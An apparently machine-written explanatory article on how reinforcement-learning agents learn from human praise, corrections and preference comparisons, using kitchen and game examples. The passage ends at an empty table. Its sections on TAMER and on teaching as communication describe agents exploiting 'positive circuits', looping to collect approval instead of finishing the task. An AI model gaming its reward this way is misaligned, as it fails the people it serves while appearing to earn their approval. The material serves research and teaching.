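# Human instruction and feedback as reward for learning agents in human-AI teams

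## What is a human-AI team in which people supply the reward?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI agents working on a shared task. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a number called a reward, and over many attempts learn to choose actions that bring more reward. A programmer usually writes the function that calculates the reward, but people can also supply it themselves by praising the agent, correcting it, choosing between two of its attempts or telling it what to do. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly in this way. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes how a reward model first learned from human feedback to score answers, and the assistant then learned to give answers that scored well.

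Teamwork complicates this because the person who judges the agent may also be working beside it, and their results depend on both of them. For example, a person and a robot might make onion soup together in a small kitchen. They fill pots, wait for the soup to cook, carry it to a serving hatch and try to serve as many bowls as they can before time runs out.

### The robot alone

Suppose first that the robot is alone in the kitchen. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, including where the robot stands, what it is holding, and how many onions are in the pot. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as stepping left or picking up a plate. Its *policy* is its rule, which may involve chance, for choosing an action in each state. Reward is *environment reward* when it comes from a written function of what happens in the task, such as 20 points for each soup served.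 The states, actions, and reward, together with the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field.

Most moves in a kitchen earn nothing by themselves. Fetching an onion pays only because a soup comes of it much later. The agent therefore aims for a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted:

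r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives later rewards less weight. For example, a soup worth 20 points that is ten steps away adds about 7 to the return if γ is 0.9, and about 18 if γ is 0.99.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the highest attainable action values could act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in every state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out a small case. Adapted to the kitchen robot, the task is to carry a bowl along a corridor of three cells to the hatch at the right-hand end. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The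 robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Heading right is then worth about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left-hand one. Trying to step left once from the middle and then heading right is worth about 0.79. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the average return the current policy would achieve from the same state. For a robot that otherwise always heads right, the detour has an advantage of about −0.18.

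The robot has to estimate these numbers by trying different actions, which takes many attempts when the only reward comes at the end of a long job.

### Adding the person

A Markov decision process has one decision-maker, and everything else in it behaves according to fixed probabilities. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman objected that this leaves no room for a second party who also adapts, and adopted a model from game theory that allows for one. In a *Markov game*, each actor has its own set of actions and a reward function, and tries to maximise its own return. The next state depends on the current state and on all the actors' simultaneous actions. Littman worked out only the case of two opponents with opposite goals and noted that this left out cooperation. For a team, researchers usually assume that all the reward functions are the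 same, so serving a soup gives both cooks the same reward.

The person in the kitchen thus becomes an actor with a policy, like the robot, but nobody programmed the person's policy and the robot cannot look it up. If the person always behaved the same way, the robot could treat them as part of the kitchen and go back to the one-agent model. But that model stops working when people change what they do as they get to know a partner.

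Sharing a reward does not settle who should do what. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the problem with a game in which two actors each choose one of three options without seeing the other's choice. If the actors are cooks and the options are plans for organising the kitchen, they earn 10 points when both choose plan A, 6 when both choose B and 4 when both choose C. They lose 20 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn nothing if only one chooses C. A single controller moving both cooks would pick A and collect 10. But if each cook learns separately while the other is still trying plans at random, A yields −3.33 on average, B yields −4.67 and C yields 1.33. Both learners drift towards C and stay there, earning 4 points instead of 10. They have the same interests but no way of settling on the same plan. In a human-AI team, the person can solve this by saying which plan to use.

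### Overcooked, the standard test kitchen

Researchers have studied this kitchen at length. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a grid, and at each time step each player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The players put three onions in a pot, where they cook for 20 steps. Putting the soup in a dish and delivering it then earns both players 20 points. Each game in the experiments lasted 400 steps.

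Each of the five layouts makes coordination hard in a different way. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job. In Coordination Ring, they have to move around a loop. In Forced Coordination, neither can reach all the equipment, so they need each other to serve a dish. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around it.

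Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with copies of themselves, or with other agents, scored very well together but much worse with a model of human play. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. In one of their examples, a person is standing near the plates with a finished soup close by. It would be efficient for the person to add an onion to the other pot and let the agent serve the soup, but the person will probably go for a plate. An agent that expects the person to add the onion also goes for a plate, so nobody fetches the onion.

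Later versions made the game harder. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes, so cooks who fail to agree on a recipe can end up with a mixed soup worth nothing. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) showed that the original is a weaker test of teamwork than it looks, because both players see everything and much of the difficulty with unfamiliar partners comes from situations that neither player has practised. On Counter Circuit, their agents averaged 163 points with the partner they had trained with and 59 with partners from other training runs. Practising from a wider range of starting situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 140. Their new version restricts what each player can see, hides the recipe from some players and provides channels for signalling.

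Most earlier methods did badly on that version, but programs written by language models have done better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the players' policies as programs and improve them by playing them with copies of themselves. These programs got the best scores with independently made partners on all six layouts. On one layout where partners must work out a convention during the game, the programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points, compared with 23 for the best of four earlier methods. All the partners were programs, so the result doesn't show how well such a player would cook with a person. Kitchens are also harder when a model has to read them from images. In *DuoCook* (2026), five vision-language models, each controlling both cooks, completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders.

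### Teacher, teammate or both

In all these kitchens, a written rule about soup determines the reward. A person can still influence what the robot learns, but how they do so depends on their role.

A teacher watches the robot cook from outside the team and comments. The survey by Retzlaff and colleagues places this work in the learning phase of a system's life, when experts rate the agent, advise actions or give demonstrations. A teammate cooks with the robot and can influence what it learns even without giving lessons, because the reward for the robot's moves depends on what the person does. Someone who cooks and comments is both teacher and teammate.

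People who work with robots on a factory floor normally have this double role. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots learning from people and treats giving feedback as a secondary task, alongside the person's main job. This probably makes the feedback harder to interpret. A cook with both hands full would give less feedback, and give it later, than someone who only has to teach, so the amount of praise would reflect the cook's workload as well as the robot's performance.

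The Markov game also does not explicitly represent what teammates think of each other. Jafari Meimandi, Bolton and Beling (2023) therefore propose, in *RL-HAT*, adding belief states, mental models and trust to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. In another extension, the assistance game, the person and the agent share one reward function that only the person knows.

### Where the reward comes from

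The reward can come from the environment, the person or both, whether the person is a teammate or an outside teacher. The robot may learn only from the points it gets for soup. It may learn only from the cook's approval, as in TAMER, an early system in which people scored an agent while it acted. Or it may get points for soup and approval for how it did the work.

The case for involving people is strongest where nobody can write down a good reward function, as in teamwork. A robot that shoves its partner aside to serve more soups still gets full marks under the Overcooked rule. The designer could subtract points for collisions, near misses and making the person wait, but each penalty needs a weight, and the right weights differ from one cook to the next. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems,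 defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. They add that a true function may not exist where people judge by taste, and not always consistently.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that earlier studies had cast doubt on whether task performance is the main driver of people's preferences among AI teammates. Its experiments also collected people's views on trust and predictability after they had played a cooperative card game with various agents, in the hope of finding something better to reward. So far, designers have little evidence to guide them. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, one measured trust and one measured whether people felt safe.

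A team score also doesn't show which actions earned it. Two cooks make dozens of moves before they earn twenty points, and both receive the same amount whoever did the work. Working out which action or team member deserves the credit is the problem of *credit assignment*. A remark from the person can narrow it down if the robot can tell what the remark is about.

### What people can put in

The simplest input is *evaluative feedback*, such as the cook saying "good" as the robot sets a plate beside the pot. When the learning algorithm treats that judgement as a number to maximise, it becomes *human reward*. In a *preference comparison*, the cook watches recordings of two shifts and picks the one in which the robot kept out of the way. The cook can also give an *instruction*, such as "Bring me a plate". In an *intervention*, the cook takes the controls, steers the robot round a spill and then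 hands control back. A camera can pick up signals that nobody means as teaching, such as a frown when the robot reaches for the wrong ingredient.

*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) sorts these methods into explicit, implicit and multi-modal. Metz and colleagues consider such a division too broad. They surveyed 141 papers and derived nine dimensions for describing any piece of feedback. The kitchen examples here are adapted to fit.

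| Dimension | Options | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | "Well done"; "fetch an onion"; "plates belong by the hatch"; a frown |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Pressing a button; a gesture |
| Engagement | Proactive or reactive | Calling out unasked; answering the robot's question |
| Target relation | Absolute or relative | "That was good"; "that was better than last time" |
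| Content level | Instance, feature, meta-level | This plate; plates in general; "I can't see the pot from here" |
| Target actuality | Observed or hypothetical | "You blocked me"; "if the pot is full, get a plate" |
| Temporal granularity | Step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | One move; one soup; one shift; the robot's habits |
| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | Thumbs up or down; a score from 1 to 5; guiding the arm by hand |
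| Exclusivity | Single or mixed | Praise alone; praise plus soup points |

Some of these distinctions, such as engagement, change what the learner may conclude. Metz and colleagues note that if the cook is free to comment at any time, the robot can treat silence as agreement, and a comment deserves more weight than an answer to a routine question. Coroiu and colleagues compared volunteered and requested feedback in virtual reality, where people shared a space with a moving robot. The volunteered feedback more closely matched how safe people felt.

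Metz and colleagues also describe the steps needed before any of this can serve as reward. The system starts with a raw measurement, such as a recording of the cook saying "no, not there". It must then translate that measurement into a target, which is the stretch of behaviour the remark is about, and a value for that target. A button press needs almost no translation. For speech, a simple version would use a classifier to label the words −1, 0 or +1. An instruction fits the same scheme if the system treats the requested behaviour as the target and gives it a high value.

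The value of feedback is often easier to determine than what the feedback is about. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that feedback may concern a particular action, a wrong guess about the person's goal, a general preference or the limits of the help the person wants, and argues against treating these as interchangeable. A cook who says "no" as the robot picks up a plate may mean that the plate is dirty, that the soup needs longer, that plates should wait until the counter is clear, or that serving is the cook's own job. A classifier returns −1 for all four, although the robot should do something different next time in each case.

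## Can human feedback replace the reward function?

An agent can learn a task from a person's approval alone, without a written reward function. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) had people teach a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for good and another for bad. But approval cannot simply replace the reward function, because an agent that tries to collect as much approval as possible over time may learn never to finish the task.

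### From key press to action

To train the kitchen robot with TAMER, a person watches it work and presses one key for good (+1) or another for bad (−1). The system spreads each press over the robot's last few moves, because people take time to react. A reward model then adjusts its predictions of the person's feedback for those moves. Of all the actions it could take next, the robot chooses the one with the highest predicted feedback, written Ĥ(s, a), where H(s, a) is the person's feedback for taking action a in state s and the hat marks the model's estimate.

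Suppose the soup is ready, and the model predicts 0.4 for fetching a plate and 0.1 for fetching an onion. The robot goes for the plate. If the person wanted to serve the soup themselves and presses "bad" a few times, the prediction for the plate falls below 0.1, and next time the robot fetches an onion. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) found that such criticism made its agents try enough different actions without added random ones. This should work less well when the person has never thought of the best action, because nothing would prompt the robot to try it.

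When the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone also suspected that people raise their standards as an agent improves, and so give less praise for the same move. They therefore wanted a model that could keep adjusting to new feedback.

### Sharing out a press

Delays in feedback caused little trouble for the first Tetris agent. Each action was the complete placement of a piece, and the agent took less than one action per second, so the trainer could respond to each one separately. Many tasks run faster. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that feedback came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it was about, with all delays in that range equally likely.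 They gave each action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the feedback was about it.

Suppose the kitchen robot moves at the same speed, and the person presses "good" just as a move ends. That move began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted to it, so its share is 0. The move before it took place between 0.30 and 0.15 seconds ago. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the 0.40-second window, so its share is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The two moves before that fall entirely inside the window and get 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 each, which brings the total to 1.

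The model now compares the value of the press with the average of its earlier predictions, weighted by each move's share. In the table below, that average is 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2. The press was worth 1, so the error is 0.8. Each prediction changes by the error times the move's share times a step size. The step size, here 0.1, limits the effect of any one press.

| Robot's move | Seconds before the press | Share of credit | Old prediction | New prediction |
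|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for a plate | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Lifts the plate | 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Sets it by the pot | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Steps back | 0.15 to 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The example keeps a separate number for every move. Actual TAMER models share features between similar situations, so praise for one plate also raises the predictions for others.

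If the person meant to praise setting the plate by the pot, three quarters of the credit went to the wrong moves. One such mistake hardly matters, because over many presses the move that regularly comes just before praise should gain more credit than moves that only happened to be close in time. Moves that always occur together remain hard to tell apart, even if the assumed delay is accurate.

Physical robots add further delays. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that learned five behaviours, from keeping a conversational distance to throwing a mock tantrum when it lost its toy. Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so the trainer's feedback could be applied to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to reduce this confusion. More training sessions failed because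 the cameras lost track of the object Nexi was supposed to respond to and the trainer did not notice. Adding an alarm solved that problem. Knox was the only trainer, so the study provides little evidence of how a newcomer would have managed.

### Why TAMER ignores future feedback

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to maximize return, which includes future rewards. A TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action, as if the discount factor were 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer already considers an action's later effects when giving feedback. For example, a cook approves of a robot fetching a plate because the soup is nearly ready, so the robot doesn't need to add up future approval to judge whether fetching the plate is useful.

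Adding it up can in fact ruin the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot is five steps from the serving hatch, the task ends when it gets there, and the person rewards every ordinary step with +1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route to the hatch is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 4.1

With a discount factor of 0.9, walking in circles forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that maximises its return will keep walking and never deliver the soup. To make delivery the better choice, the person would have to reward the last step with more than 10. With a factor of 0.99, circling is worth 100, so the last step would need a reward of more than 100.

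A person can unintentionally teach a robot to walk in circles, because the praise only has to outweigh the criticism over one lap. If the person presses "good" whenever the robot moves towards the hatch, but "bad" only some of the times it turns back, the robot gains reward overall by going back and forth. Knox and Stone (2012) called this the *positive circuits* problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

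People tend to be generous with reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed 46 earlier training sessions in Tetris and Mountain Car and found that 45 trainers had given more positive than negative reward, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

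The researchers then used a conventional learning algorithm to maximise the feedback predicted by the reward models of 19 Mountain Car trainers, at different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The agents earned more predicted approval than before but failed at the task. This test is limited because the trainers had originally taught agents that ignored the future, and might have given different feedback to agents that considered it.

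A second experiment removed that weakness. Online participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and each robot used the same discount factor during training and testing. Success fell as the discount factor rose. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the reward model contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers tried to adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers whose feedback was mainly negative still created a positive circuit.

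Knox and Stone also found a way for a robot to look ahead safely, at least in a small maze. When the robot reached the goal, they sent it back to the start, where it could go on earning approval, instead of ending the task. In the kitchen example, every route would then be worth 10, and even a small bonus at the hatch would make delivery the best choice. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned well this way, and seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots in that group found another way, while none of those with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

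This worked because the program could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When the program concentrated on squares near the robot, as most practical algorithms do, the median robot first reached the goal after 250 steps instead of 70. This was probably again because trainers were generous with praise, which made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones. For applications at that time, Knox and Stone recommended ignoring future reward.

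TAMER requires more work from the trainer. A robot that looks ahead can learn from approval at the hatch, whereas a TAMER robot needs guidance at each corner on the way. That may be reasonable for someone whose only job is teaching, but it would be much harder for a cook who is also trying to finish a soup.

These results suggest that human feedback can replace the reward function in some methods. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as reward replacement because the agent maximises predicted approval instead of a task reward. It classes COACH, which uses feedback to adjust the policy, as guidance. But a central insight of this research, according to the review, is that human feedback is not the kind of reward a Markov decision process assumes. TAMER can do without a written reward function because it assumes less about the feedback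 than an ordinary learner would.

### From Tetris to Atari

In the 2008 Tetris experiment, TAMER agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. The best comparable method that Knox and Stone listed cleared 5 lines at that stage, and 50 after 120 games. Several others had learned nothing after 100 games. After thousands of games, however, some of those methods far outperformed TAMER, and one reached 586,103 lines. Most of the nine human trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent.

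The same trade-off appeared in Mountain Car, but it was smaller. Over 20 attempts, agents trained by 19 people did better in total than two versions of a standard learning algorithm, mainly because they started well. The version that Knox and Stone had tuned for longer training caught up after about five attempts. Trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others, but there were only four of them.

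Both agents predicted feedback from a weighted sum of features, which is too simple when the agent sees only the pixels on a screen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Such a network would normally need far more feedback than one person can provide. The researchers therefore trained part of it beforehand, on random play, to compress two successive screen images (51,200 pixel values in total) into 100 numbers. During training, the system also stored all the feedback and kept learning from it, updating every 10 steps even though new feedback arrived only about every 25.

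Deep TAMER handles delay by using a press of +1 as the target for each recent move, whereas the original TAMER divides the +1 among them. The loss for one move is w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)², where h is the press and the weight w is the probability that the press was about that move. Warnell and colleagues allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at 20 frames per second a single press could affect about 76 frames.

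Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Bowling. The agents' average score passed their trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. The original TAMER and two leading reinforcement learning algorithms failed to learn a useful policy from the same images. Earlier work had found that the two algorithms still struggled after 50 to 100 million steps. Bowling suits human feedback especially well because the game awards points only after the ball reaches the pins, while a person can approve of a good starting position immediately.

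### Fifty trainers and three games

That success came from one game and nine trainers, so it was unclear how far it would extend. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) ran a larger test on a platform they had built for live experiments with people and AI agents. Fifty people took six short cognitive tests and then trained an agent in each of three games. The agents used a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers had adapted for continuous actions, such as choosing any point on a map to move to. For comparison, two standard algorithms learned from the games' own rewards for the same length of time.

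| Game | Agent's task | Training time | Human-trained agents compared with standard learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Knock down pins | 5 minutes | Better, by about 10 points among the 15 trainers with the highest cognitive scores |
| Find Treasure | Explore a maze and reach a chest | 10 minutes | Learned faster |
| 1v1 Hide-and-Seek | Find and catch a fleeing opponent in a maze | 10 minutes | About the same |

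Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern was similar for all 50 trainers and conclude that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks. Moves in Hide-and-Seek are also harder for the trainer to judge, because whether a move was good depends on where the opponent goes next.

In Bowling, the human-trained agents went through an average of 1,358 learning updates and the standard ones 600, so some of the human-trained agents' lead may come from the extra updates. Find Treasure provides a fairer comparison, since the human-trained agents had slightly fewer updates and still learned faster. But in that game, agents trained by a program that gave accurate, immediate feedback on top of the game's own reward did better than those trained by people. This suggests that late or mistaken feedback held the human-trained agents back. All of these comparisons cover only a few minutes of training,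 while a standard algorithm can keep training overnight without tiring a human trainer.

People with higher overall scores on the cognitive tests tended to train better agents in all three games, but the link was statistically clear only in Find Treasure. In that game, people who trained better agents tended to be better at predicting a ball's movement, rotating shapes mentally and fitting shapes together. In Hide-and-Seek, they tended to have faster reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick trainers gave feedback in time for the system to connect it with the right moves. The system allowed for a delay of at most one second in Hide-and-Seek, so it would have credited any slower feedback entirely to the wrong moves.

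The researchers treat these findings as exploratory. They dropped one test because nearly everyone did equally well on it. The other five tests and the three games allow fifteen pairings, so chance could easily produce one apparent link but is less likely to produce all four. Even if the links are real, some third factor may explain them. People who play a lot of video games, for instance, might have both quick reactions and a better idea of what the agent should do. If reaction time itself matters, measuring each person's delay might help more than looking for faster trainers.

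### Choosing between two clips

A person can also judge the agent afterwards, by watching two short recordings and picking the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. The system selected pairs of clips for people to compare and trained a reward model on their choices, while the agent learned from the rewards the model predicted. Unlike a TAMER agent, this agent maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so the model served as a reward function in the usual sense.

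The link between choices and rewards is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives every step in a clip a number, and R is the sum of those numbers over the clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as A's sum increases relative to the other. Chess rating systems similarly predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

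Suppose each clip shows the kitchen robot making three moves. In clip A, it lifts a plate, carries it across the kitchen and sets it by the pot, and the reward model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. In clip B, it walks to the shelf, waits and moves aside, and the predicted rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 0.73. But the person chooses B, because in clip A the robot cut across their path. Training then lowers the predictions for the moves in A and raises those for the moves in B. If the model stores a separate prediction for each move and the step size is 0.1, every prediction changes by 0.073. The sums become 1.78 and 1.22, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.64.

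All three moves in A lose the same amount, although only carrying the plate caused the trouble. Identifying that move as the cause requires more comparisons, including some in which the robot carries a plate without getting in the way.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. They also trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs this way helped less than one might expect and made the results worse on some tasks.

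The contractors took about 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips. Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons. With 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, the agents learned most of the original tasks without seeing the true reward, and feedback covered less than 1% of their interactions. About an hour was enough to teach new behaviours, such as a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same formula to choices about which of two drives by an autonomous vehicle was more ethical.

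Comparisons avoid some of the problems of live feedback. Reaction time no longer matters, because each judgment is recorded for specific clips. A generous trainer is also less of a problem, since nobody can prefer both clips. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the formula's result, provided that the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero, so general encouragement can no longer create positive circuits. Such circuits are still possible, because a lap of better-than-average steps would have a positive total reward.

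Many people also find comparing easier than scoring. *CueLearner* (2025) gives this as a reason for the popularity of preference methods, but adds that they can require many human judgements. In 15 minutes, someone who takes 3 to 5 seconds per pair makes 180 to 300 choices, while Deep TAMER typically collected around 1,000 presses. A choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was.

The agent also learns more slowly from comparisons. Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano's method needed around 10 million steps in a simulator while people were giving feedback, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps of live play. A robot in a real kitchen cannot make 10 million moves during a training session. Comparisons suit a cook who has time to review recordings after the shift and a system that can practise between reviews, while live feedback can change what the robot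 does with the next plate.

Scoring each clip separately removes the need to compare pairs, but again makes it unclear what the numbers mean. In a study with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns. The paper interprets this as a sign that people value things the written reward leaves out. That may be right, but inconsistent scoring would produce the same pattern.

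*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system that learns from a person's live scores and continues with predicted scores after the person leaves. Pref-GUIDE turns live scores given within a short stretch of time into preferences. If a cook scores one move 0.3 and another 0.6 a few seconds later, the system records that the second was better. It never compares a morning score with an evening one, so a cook who becomes stricter during the day causes little confusion.

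## What do people mean when they praise or correct an agent?

Most of the methods described so far treat a press of "good" as a judgment of what the agent has just done, but people often mean something else. They may want to encourage the agent, point out what it should do next, or show that it has improved on its earlier attempts. They also convey information when they don't press anything.

### Baking a cake with Sophie

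In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal ran an early test of whether human feedback behaves like reward. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

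Participants could not give Sophie orders or move anything themselves. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from rewards. The algorithm ignored which object people had clicked on, but the clicks helped the researchers see what people were trying to say.

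If people were rewarding past actions, their clicks should have landed on the object Sophie had just used, but for eight participants, fewer than half of the clicks did. The researchers also looked at praise for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had not yet achieved anything with these objects, so the praise could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 people gave messages of this kind, although the instructions had described the messages as feedback. A method like TAMER would credit such praise to whatever the robot had just done.

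On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most people were already sending more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to motivate the robot, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Criticism may also have seemed pointless, since a Q-learning agent does not visibly react to it. The researchers planned a version in which Sophie would respond to criticism by undoing the last action, for example by putting down the spoon it had just picked up.

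The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall. For many people it approached or passed one. Participants said they had come to realise that their messages were helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also tried clicking on objects, noticed that it made no difference, and stopped. Both conclusions were correct, although nobody had told participants how the algorithm worked. But Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, and participants gave more rewards later in training.

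The study was small, a software error interrupted four sessions, and the participants knew more about machine learning than most people. Still, all but one taught Sophie to bake the cake, with an algorithm that treated every message as ordinary reward.

### Incentive or comment?

A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet might expect the child to think "this is how I get sweets" or "this must be the right thing to do". In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied which of these responses people have in mind when they teach. If the sweet is an incentive, the teacher has to set the rewards so that doing the whole task earns the most. If it is a comment on the child's behaviour, the learner has to work out what behaviour the teacher wants.

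The two cases look the same when the learner makes only one choice. They differ on a longer task, where someone who praises every correct step easily creates a positive circuit, a loop of praise that never leads to the goal. Someone setting incentives should avoid creating such a loop.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a path across a grid of nine tiles to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw every possible move, made by 24 different dogs, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. Feedback from 36 of the people contained at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would exploit. When a loop mixed treats and scolding, the researchers relied on that person's opinion of whether a dog would like the mixture. A six-step lap up the path and back through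 the garden earned an average total of 1.20, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1.

Participants differed in what they praised. Fifteen participants praised moves towards the house and punished the rest. Another 16 praised any move that kept the dog on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this second pattern, and they suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. Similarly, someone who praises the kitchen robot for carrying a plate may mean that the action is correct or merely that it is allowed.

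The second experiment helps show whether people correct the incentives once a dog has learned the task. In it, 37 people taught a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over several simulated days. By the last day, when the dog walked the six-step lap, people had reduced their praise for correct steps, but the lap still earned 0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the lap's total was positive for 24 of the 37 people. In a longer version, 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days. They still praised correct steps, but the lap now earned 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero. This result is the weakest part of the evidence, because praise that fades for long enough starts to resemble a workable incentive.

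In the last set of experiments, the learners actually responded to feedback. Three studies with 180 people each compared six learning programs, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as comments. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as comments reliably went into the house. A simulated teacher with well-chosen incentives could teach all six the task, but human teachers did not cut back their praise when a learner exploited it. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse it tended to do. The result was similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

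All the learners were virtual, none was presented as a robot, and the researchers had designed the grid to make the two kinds of teaching diverge. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment* (2020), similarly found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

### Better than usual

TAMER assumes that people judge an agent against a fixed standard, so the same move in the same situation should earn the same feedback whether the agent is a beginner or an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. In the first two rounds, some people trained a dog that walked straight through the green squares, some trained one that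 took an unnecessary detour around them, and some trained one that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and people gave feedback on the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50.

| What the dog did in rounds 1 and 2 | Mean response in round 3 | Median response |
|---|---|---|
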